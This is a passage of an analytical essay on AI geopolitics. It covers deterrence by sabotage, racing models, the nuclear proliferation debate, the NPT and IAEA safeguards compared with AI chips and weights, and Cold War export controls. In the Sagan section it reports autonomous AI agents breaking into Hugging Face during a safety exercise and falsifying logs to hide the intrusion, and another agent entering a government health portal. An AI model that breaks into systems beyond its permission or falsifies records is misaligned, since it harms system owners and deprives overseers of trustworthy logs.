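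It is also unclear which step should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about the point when AI does AI research by itself and improves very quickly. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a line drawn there would leave rivals too little time to react, and that they need an earlier and clearer one. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that rivals can work out thresholds by talking to each other, and that some doubt about the exact line would make everyone more careful. But an early line could forbid work that American and Chinese companies already do routinely, and rivals might not notice a late one until someone had crossed it.

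The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Under MAIM, a government threatens to attack first over a danger that is still a forecast, whereas under mutual assured destruction it threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, but warns that it could lead to war. If companies protected their data centres well against hackers and other saboteurs, only missile attacks would be left, which would be "a dangerously unstable situation".

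*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that the threat would discourage the bid in the first place, and that careful management could prevent escalation. This makes some sense, since a government has little reason to fund a project it expects to lose. But the safest forms of sabotage are secret, which makes them poor warnings. A company whose training run failed might blame its own engineers and start again. *Against racing to AGI* also considers it implausible that deterrence would do more than slow AI down, which is roughly what Stuxnet did to Iran's nuclear programme. A delay could still be useful if governments negotiated in the meantime.

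Wang now leads Meta's AI work. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A Chinese government that believed him would have reason to fear an American project even if it fully trusted American intentions.

### When more competitors mean less care

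Keeping rivals level carries its own risk, because developers in a close race may take fewer precautions. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader that is ahead by Δ adopts a safety level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At exact parity Δ is zero, so the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain. Parity, which arms controllers spent decades seeking, is therefore the worst condition in this model, though hardly anyone would expect real laboratories to abandon precautions entirely.

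With more competitors, the gap between the best and second-best teams is more likely to be small. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman draw each team's capability at random from a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 1 and there are *n* teams, the average gap is 1/(*n* + 1). When enmity is complete (*e* = 1) and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster is one minus this gap, or *n*/(*n* + 1). The chance is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three, 83 per cent with five and 91 per cent with ten.

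The result depends on the assumptions. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, the leading team tends to be further ahead, and the risk is lower for any number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability and hardly minds losing, a third team can make the race slightly safer, because the best of three teams is probably more capable than the better of two and can take more care without falling behind.

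Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can increase the danger, because a team that learns it is only just behind may cut its safety work to overtake. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to watch one another. A laboratory could use the same inspections that reassure a government that nobody is about to dominate to work out how much testing it would have to skip to win.

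The model leaves out most of what worries opponents of a monopoly. It assumes that a safe winner never abuses its power and that the losing teams don't attack it. It also assumes that nobody shares safety research, although a method that one company published could make every other company's AI safer at little cost. The teams can't sign an agreement to slow down either.

In the racing model, parity is dangerous while an unrestricted race continues. If rivals agreed not to build the system they were racing to build, parity would no longer push them to skip tests. Nuclear parity was safer partly because neither superpower expected to win by building one more bomb, although both built thousands more.

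Lower enmity reduces the danger in the racing model. The war model has a similar remedy, because a rising state that could bind itself to share what it later gains would remove the reason for war. A country leading in AI that wanted to be safe would look for commitments it couldn't easily break, such as letting rivals hold its model weights.

### Waltz, Sagan and the number of nuclear states

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that wars usually begin because leaders expect to win with acceptable losses, and that no leader can expect this against a country with even a few nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. In his view, a small country doesn't need to match a larger country's arsenal to be safe, so it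 has no need to join an arms race.

Scott Sagan of Stanford answered Waltz in a book they wrote together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995). Sagan objected that Waltz wrote about rational states, while military organisations with routines, rivalries and bad habits manage the weapons. Officers may favour preventive war, neglect to protect their missiles, or have accidents and hide them.

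Sagan had found many such accidents in American archives. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, thinking that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

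Both men could claim some support from South Asia. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir, and more than a thousand soldiers died. This was a war between two nuclear states, which Waltz's theory makes unlikely, but it stayed small, as his theory predicts. Both men's views are hard to test because two nuclear states have never fought a nuclear war, and eighty years without one may be evidence of stability or of luck.

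Waltz's argument is hard to apply to AI because it depends on a weapon whose effects everyone can predict, and on each country being able to strike back after an attack. A government with a good AI model doesn't know what a rival's slightly better one could do to it, or whether its own would still work after a cyberattack. This would bring back the uncertainty that Waltz thought nuclear weapons had removed.

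Sagan's argument applies much more easily. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Reuters reporting that in July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. OpenAI had ample money and staff and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment. If it could have such accidents, so could any other holder of advanced AI, which supports the argument for having fewer holders.

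### What the rivals have agreed on AI

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported. The promise was sensible, but it included no way to check that either country kept it.

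Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Washington in September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for discussing AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's term for AI.

A channel like this could reduce the danger that MAIM creates. If governments expect their rivals to sabotage data centres, they may mistake an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that AI agents loose in its power grid or other infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. A phone call would help if the caller knew what had happened.

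Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology whom VOA interviewed, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to share. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asks who would be at each end of the line, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. The channel is mostly an intention until the governments settle such questions.

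Before the three-way summit in Shenzhen in November, American, Chinese and Russian officials were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command, the systems through which leaders would order an attack. They aimed to prevent automated decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) attributes this to a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources. Russia was the most cautious about formal limits because they might restrict its armed forces, according to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reports that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia was ready to talk about nuclear disarmament but that China did not want it on the agenda.

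Russia's caution is hard to reconcile with its complaints about uncontrolled American AI, but Russia has a reason for it. A country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a largely automatic one, known as Perimeter, in the 1980s.

Trump, Putin and Xi met on 19 November. In their declaration, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, points out that they set no timetable and agreed no reductions. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply.

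Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", two years before they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. The five official nuclear powers repeated the sentence in The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Because the same words have come before both disarmament and war, they are little help in predicting what these three governments will do.

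Trump and Xi also talked separately in Shenzhen. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate to keep AI always under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the two leaders had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA notes that this did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

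Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is vague because he did not define a major operation. A commander who approves whatever a computer recommends is also "involved", and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that officers under pressure might come to do that. Bessent's version also does not address the AI race. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and that the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips four days earlier.

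An agreement on human control could therefore prevent some accidents without affecting the shift in power that might lead a rival to attack. To address that shift, the US and Chinese governments would have to limit how far either could get ahead, or offer some guarantee to whichever fell behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

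## Sharing nuclear technology under inspection

No agreement limits how far ahead in AI one country can get. For nuclear technology, governments agreed on a partial solution in the 1950s and 1960s. A few states kept the bomb, and the others could have reactors, fuel and training if they let inspectors in. Putin appealed to this arrangement in 2017, when he promised that Russia would share its AI know-how "the same way we share our nuclear technologies today" (translation printed in Fortune, 2017).

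### From Atoms for Peace to the IAEA

Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) that the American atomic monopoly had ended several years earlier. He expected that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually have the knowledge too, so he proposed sharing it for peaceful uses. Governments with nuclear stockpiles would give some of their uranium and other fissionable material, which fuels both reactors and bombs, to an international agency. The agency would guard this material and distribute it for use in electricity, medicine and farming. These contributions would also leave less material for weapons. Eisenhower thought a great virtue of the plan was that governments could begin before they agreed on worldwide inspection, the issue that had divided them over the Baruch Plan.

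The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. Its statute requires it to spread civil nuclear technology and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Its members are legally equal, and each has one vote in the General Conference. But the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology get seats on the Board of Governors, which runs the agency, while most others must be elected.

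Eisenhower's bank of material never became important. The United States and the Soviet Union preferred to deal directly with customers they chose, and both went on building bombs. Since 2019 the agency has kept a small bank in Kazakhstan for members that can't get fuel on the market. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to load one large reactor. The agency became best known for inspection, which Eisenhower had put off.

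### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, then drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together to prevent this. It opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Non-proliferation means stopping a dangerous technology from reaching more holders.

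The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition, and a country that first tested a device later cannot qualify.

| Article | The five weapon states | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
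| I and II | Must not hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them | Must not make, receive or seek help with nuclear weapons |
| III | May export nuclear material only if the buyer accepts inspection | Must accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material |
| IV | Should help others with peaceful uses if they can | Have an "inalienable right" to peaceful uses, without discrimination |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | The same |

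Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons had to forgo them at once and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline or inspections. Article IV gives other states a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, but leaves open how much anyone must supply and at what price. Each of the five can also block any amendment. The treaty originally required its parties to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, which gave the other states some leverage, but in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

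The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives opponents of an AI monopoly a good deal of support. Almost every government has accepted, in binding law, that the benefits of a powerful technology should be open to all and that poor countries deserve particular help. WAICO's members have not made each other any promises as definite as the treaty's Articles III and IV.

Supporters of an American lead can also cite the NPT, because nearly every government agreed in it that a dangerous capability should stay with the few countries that already had it. An AI treaty on this pattern might let countries that had trained frontier models by a certain date keep them, while the rest gave up training their own in return for access. Based on the evidence in 2026, two countries would qualify, and Russia would not be one of them. Countries that did not qualify could object, as India did to the NPT. India had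 not tested a bomb by the treaty's 1967 cutoff and refused to join, and its foreign minister later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

Russia's position is therefore awkward. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) cites an estimate that nine countries had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, and that Russia and the United States had 90 per cent of them. Alimov called the same degree of concentration in AI alarming. He could answer that a country can do without warheads, but its hospitals may come to need AI. That is a fair reason to treat civil AI like reactors, but it doesn't apply to a model that is also a weapon.

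Of the nine nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which Article X permits on three months' notice. Nine is still far fewer than Kennedy feared. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also kept countries such as West Germany and Japan from building bombs.

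### The failed review of 2026

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the immediate failure to a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence, but Iran refused it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. The Americans then tried to save the paragraphs on improving future reviews, but Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear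 Risks* (2026).

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five weapon states, divided on nearly everything else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. The final version no longer called for a successor to New START, criticised growing arsenals, or stated the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. It also dropped a reference to human control over nuclear weapons. Six months later, American, Chinese and Russian officials were discussing that subject ahead of the Shenzhen summit.

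The treaty remains in force. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) argues that its weakness is now political, because the nuclear-weapon states demand that others keep their promises while modernising their own arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that Washington and Moscow cooperated at the 1985 review, when arsenals were near their Cold War peak, so hostility alone doesn't explain the failure. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 review* (2026) still found disagreement over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

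If a developing country were offered later access to AI in return for limiting its own AI now, it would have reason to ask for dates and quantities. The states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons got neither for the nuclear powers' disarmament, and they are still asking for both after 56 years.

### Soviet help to China

In October 1957 the Soviet Union went beyond sharing reactors and secretly agreed to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make its own. Soviet specialists helped build a plant at Lanzhou to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leaders wrote that they would not send the bomb. They cited talks with the United States and Britain about banning nuclear tests, though Nikita Khrushchev had also begun to distrust Mao Zedong, who spoke calmly about surviving a nuclear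 war.

In 1960 Khrushchev withdrew the specialists. Chinese engineers finished the work without them and called the project "596", after the year and month of the Soviet letter. When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, its government said it wanted to "break the nuclear monopoly of the nuclear powers". China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the five recognised weapon states, and has since had the same interest as the other four in keeping the group closed.

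The Soviet Union cancelled its promise to China after twenty months, which supports Putin's warning about relying on a foreign supplier. But the cancellation came too late to stop China from getting the bomb, because withdrawing the Soviet engineers could not undo what they had already taught. A government that shares dangerous technology and then changes its mind may end up facing a new nuclear power that resents it.

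### Reactors, fuel and Bushehr

Moscow later supplied reactors but withheld the technology for making bomb material. A country can make that material by enriching uranium to about 90 per cent uranium-235, compared with under 5 per cent in ordinary reactor fuel, or by reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. A customer that buys its fuel and returns it after use has no civil need for an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

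Russia applied this approach at Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, where a German company had started a power station in the 1970s and left after the 1979 revolution. Russia agreed to finish it in 1995. That year Boris Yeltsin also gave up a plan to sell Iran an enrichment plant, after American objections. The arrangement has four parts:

1. Russia builds the reactor and trains the people who run it.
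2. Russia sells the low-enriched fuel.
3. IAEA inspectors check that the fuel stays where it should be.
4. Once the used fuel has cooled for several years, Russia takes it back, with the plutonium inside it.

The Bushehr reactor began supplying electricity in 2011, and nobody has shown that Iran used it to make bomb material. But sharing this reactor safely did not stop Iran from building enrichment plants elsewhere, with designs from a Pakistani smuggling network. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

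Iran defended uranium enrichment partly by arguing that foreign suppliers might cut off its fuel. Russia gave it some evidence in 2007 by holding back the first fuel for the Bushehr reactor for months, while the UN Security Council was pressing Iran to stop enriching. Russia said Iran had paid late, which Iran denied. The fuel arrived that December, but even a short delay showed customers that Russia controlled the supply.

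Other Russian projects give the customer even less control. Under a 2010 agreement, a subsidiary of Russia's state nuclear company builds, owns and runs the Akkuyu plant in Turkey, and Turkey buys much of the electricity at a fixed price for 15 years. This resembles renting an AI model that runs on a foreign company's servers, except that the plant is in Turkey. Putin denies that such deals make Russia's partners dependent. Ukraine's experience suggests that a country can stop relying on Russia, but only slowly. Ukraine tested American fuel in a Soviet-designed reactor in 2005 but stopped buying Russian fuel only after the 2022 invasion.

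### Does civil help spread weapons?

India is the standard example of civil nuclear help that led to a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier required inspections. India extracted plutonium from the used fuel in its own plant and exploded a device on 18 May 1974, calling it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The term was more plausible then than it is now, because under Article V of the NPT the weapon states had promised to make the benefits of such explosions available to others cheaply, for uses such as digging canals.

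A critic of sharing would conclude from India's case that even a research reactor can lead to a bomb. A defender would reply that India had never signed the NPT and that nobody was inspecting the reactor. Both are right about the facts, so this case alone can't settle the question.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, looked for a general pattern in more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to end up with weapons. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors. He argues that the help makes a bomb cheaper to build and gives leaders confidence that they could build one, and that they are especially likely to try if their country later faces a threat. He concludes that no civil assistance is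 "proliferation-proof".

The main difficulty is that suppliers favour some countries over others. In a companion study using the same kind of data, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that they prefer allies, fellow democracies and countries that share their enemies. A country with dangerous neighbours may therefore be more likely both to receive a reactor and to want a bomb, without one causing the other. Fuhrmann controlled for military disputes, but no variable captures every threat a government fears. Some governments may also have sought civil nuclear help because they already wanted weapons.

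A year later, Matthew Kroenig and three other scholars challenged the article in *Correspondence* (2010), an exchange with its author. In a separate 2009 study, Kroenig had found that states were more likely to get the bomb if they received sensitive help, meaning weapon designs, bomb-grade material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. If such help matters most, Yeltsin was right to treat a reactor and an enrichment plant differently.

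In a 2014 article, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid programme. They found that, since 1971, countries receiving aid for making or processing nuclear fuel had been more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This finding is uncomfortable for the agency because it also carries out the inspections. It fits Kroenig's view that the kind of help matters, but these projects were generally much more modest than the transfers he studied.

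In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a country technically more able to build a bomb. But he argues that it also brings foreign scrutiny, which makes a secret weapons project more likely to be discovered, and that sanctions would hurt more because they could stop the country's power stations. Miller studies power programmes rather than aid agreements, so he and Fuhrmann could both be partly right.

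All these studies rely on few cases. About thirty countries have explored nuclear weapons, and ten have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six bombs. Dating one programme differently can therefore change a result. In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested the usual statistical explanations for proliferation and found that most predicted it poorly.

Even a large relative effect can leave the risk small for any one country. Suppose a country without help has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting a weapons programme, and help triples that chance. Over 30 years, the chance rises from about 3 per cent to about 9 per cent. A supplier might accept that increase for one customer, but with fifty customers it should expect about three extra weapons programmes.

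The four countries that first built nuclear weapons after 1970 (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) had all received foreign research reactors. But the uranium in Pakistan's first bombs was enriched in centrifuges based on civil designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from his job with a Dutch contractor. Khan later sold the designs to other governments, including Iran's. The danger at an AI laboratory is closer to this theft by an employee with access to secrets than to the sharing of technology under an aid agreement.

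### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check that a shared technology is not turned into weapons. For nuclear material they work much like checking the stock in a warehouse. Inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what they find:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much unused bomb-grade material within about a month.

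Inspectors can account for nuclear material fairly easily at a power station, where the fuel comes in large sealed assemblies. Bushehr's reactor holds 163 of them, and inspectors can count them, seal containers and install cameras. Accounting is much harder where the material is a liquid or powder. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors then depend more on cameras and on frequent checks at each stage of the process. This gives suppliers another reason to export reactors but keep such plants in their own countries.

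Inspectors can't find a secret plant by counting declared material. Iraq was a member of the NPT and under regular inspection when it ran a large hidden enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's members then agreed on stronger inspection rules, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state may choose to accept. It gives inspectors access to more places and lets them wipe surfaces for dust, because uranium particles too small to see can show how highly the material was enriched.

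Inspectors also can't make a government stop developing nuclear weapons. In 1992 they found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

### Comparing nuclear material with chips and weights

AI chips share some of the properties that make nuclear inspection possible. Model weights share almost none.

| Property | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
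|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | High; few plants make bomb-grade material | High at the factory, but companies make millions a year | None once somebody publishes or steals a copy |
| Counting | By weight or by fuel assembly | By serial number | Pointless, since anyone can make another copy |
| Detection | Radiation and tiny particles | Large clusters by their power use and heat; single chips hardly at all | Almost impossible on a private computer |
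| Dangerous amount | A few kilograms | Uncertain, and falling as methods improve | One copy, with enough chips to run it |
| Civil and military versions | Reactor fuel can't explode without more enrichment | The same | The same, though developers can add safeguards |
| Taking it back | Possible | Possible, but the chip may already have done its work | Impossible |

Chips are most like uranium when they are first made, because they all come from a handful of factories. Inspectors could record each chip there and later check that it was in the declared data centre. Their records would be incomplete from the start, however, if smugglers supplied as much of China's computing power as Epoch AI estimates. A government could also spread chips among many small sites, which would be inconvenient for training a model but much harder to detect than a cluster drawing 150 megawatts.

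A less obvious difficulty is that the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI model keeps falling. A plutonium bomb still takes a few kilograms, as it did in 1945, so the IAEA can use the same threshold for decades. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability went on falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train now would take about 3,700 chips of the same type in three years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold and would soon be counting the computers of universities and ordinary companies.

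Inspectors can detect stolen nuclear material by checking stocks against records, but this method cannot detect the theft of a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte or two, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

The closest AI equivalent to Bushehr is access over the internet. The customer gets answers and the supplier keeps the weights, just as Iran gets electricity and Russia takes back the plutonium. Customers can partly undo this separation by distillation, which means training their own model on the answers, whereas Iran can't get plutonium from electricity. A country can also store several years of reactor fuel without having a weapon, but to keep a reserve of AI it would have to hold the weights, and the supplier would then lose control of how people use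 the model.

AI inspectors would also have to visit the countries that lead in AI. Under the NPT, inspectors mostly visit states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civil plants to open. A body modelled on the IAEA could inspect data centres in Kenya and Norway and still miss the main danger, because the most capable models and most of the chips are in the United States and China. For inspections to be useful, those two governments would have to accept the kind of scrutiny that the nuclear-weapon states have never allowed in their bomb factories.

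## Export controls and claims to a right of access

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were promised reactors and training in return. Nobody offered such a bargain for computers, machine tools or chip factories. The United States and its allies withheld advanced versions of these from communist countries for most of the Cold War. Developing countries used their majority at the UN to claim a right to advanced technology. Both efforts offer evidence on how long a government can keep AI chips from a rival and whether demanding them at the UN is likely to work.

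### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members, eventually 17 of them, had a gentlemen's agreement, not a treaty, to refuse certain exports to the Soviet Union, its allies and China. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes three lists, covering weapons, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which contained "dual-use" products, such as computers and jet engines, that had both civilian and military uses. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976.

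A company that wanted to sell a banned computer could ask its own government to seek an exception from CoCom in Paris, where any member could block the sale. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those it rejected. The low rejection rate understates the embargo's effect, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. American firms, which led the world in computers, accounted for a large share of the requests. French officials complained that members blocked sales of products they couldn't yet make themselves and changed their minds once they could.

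CoCom also could not punish anyone. Each government enforced the rules under its own laws, and companies could lie to their governments. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) puts CoCom's permanent staff at about a dozen and its annual budget at roughly $500,000.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 a Soviet trading organisation with KGB connections bought four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. Each could shape a ship's propeller by moving along nine axes at once, and CoCom banned sales of machines with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a two-axis model, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls under a similar false description. The four machines cost $17.4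 million, and Toshiba Machine sold four smaller ones for $10.7 million in 1983. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make smoother propellers, which are harder for an enemy to hear.

Norway and Japan admitted the violations in 1987, and both houses of the US Congress voted for trade sanctions against the companies, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy were little more than guesses, ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, partly because John Walker, an American spying for the Soviets, had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could track them.

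In a voluntary embargo, a company that obeys the rules loses sales to one that doesn't. Toshiba Machine at first refused the Soviet buyers but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported.

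### How far the embargo slowed Soviet technology

Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet buying and stealing had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Neither source was neutral, since Mountain was judging his own programme and the department wanted tighter rules. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* reports a panel's 1987 conclusion that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be catching up. Because that figure is an average across technologies, the gap in microelectronics could still have been shrinking.

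CoCom did not necessarily cause the gap. Soviet managers had production quotas to meet and little to gain from trying anything new. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes a chemical plant whose managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* blames infighting over scarce computers for wasting much of what did get through. The National Academies panel thought relying on outdated Western equipment might even have widened the Soviet lag.

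Historians and analysts still disagree about how much Western export controls held back the Soviet Union. A Hoover Institution review reports that even studies designed to measure the controls' effect found no substantial evidence that it was significant. *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello's master's thesis on computers, argues that the controls and the Soviet response to them together widened the gap far more than anyone had anticipated. According to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the best indirect evidence that controls hurt may be how hard Moscow lobbied against them. That is a fair point, though governments also lobby against tariffs that only cost them money. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. The most defensible estimate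 seems to be that controls delayed Soviet electronics by a few years, on top of problems the Soviet system had created for itself.

### The groups that followed

CoCom disbanded in March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. Members keep a common list of sensitive goods and exchange information, but each decides for itself what to export. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Russia has obstructed updates to the list, which is one reason the United States has controlled AI chips through its own laws and separate deals with allies.

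Countries that supply nuclear equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and later agreed to sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In 2008 they made an exception for India, because the United States wanted it as a partner and pressed the other members to agree.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, restricts exports of rockets able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In 1993 Russia cancelled, under American pressure, a plan to teach India to build cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel. It sold India finished engines instead. India successfully flew its own cryogenic engine in 2014, so the cancellation delayed India by at most two decades.

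### The New International Economic Order

In May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a declaration on a "New International Economic Order" sought by developing countries. Oil exporters had just quadrupled the price of oil, and governments that sold copper or bauxite hoped to raise their prices too. Developing countries wanted better prices for raw materials, control over foreign companies, and access to modern science and technology. That December the Assembly adopted a charter giving every state the right to benefit from scientific and technological advances. The vote was 120 to 6, with 10 abstentions. The six opponents included the United States, Britain and West Germany, whose companies owned much of the technology.

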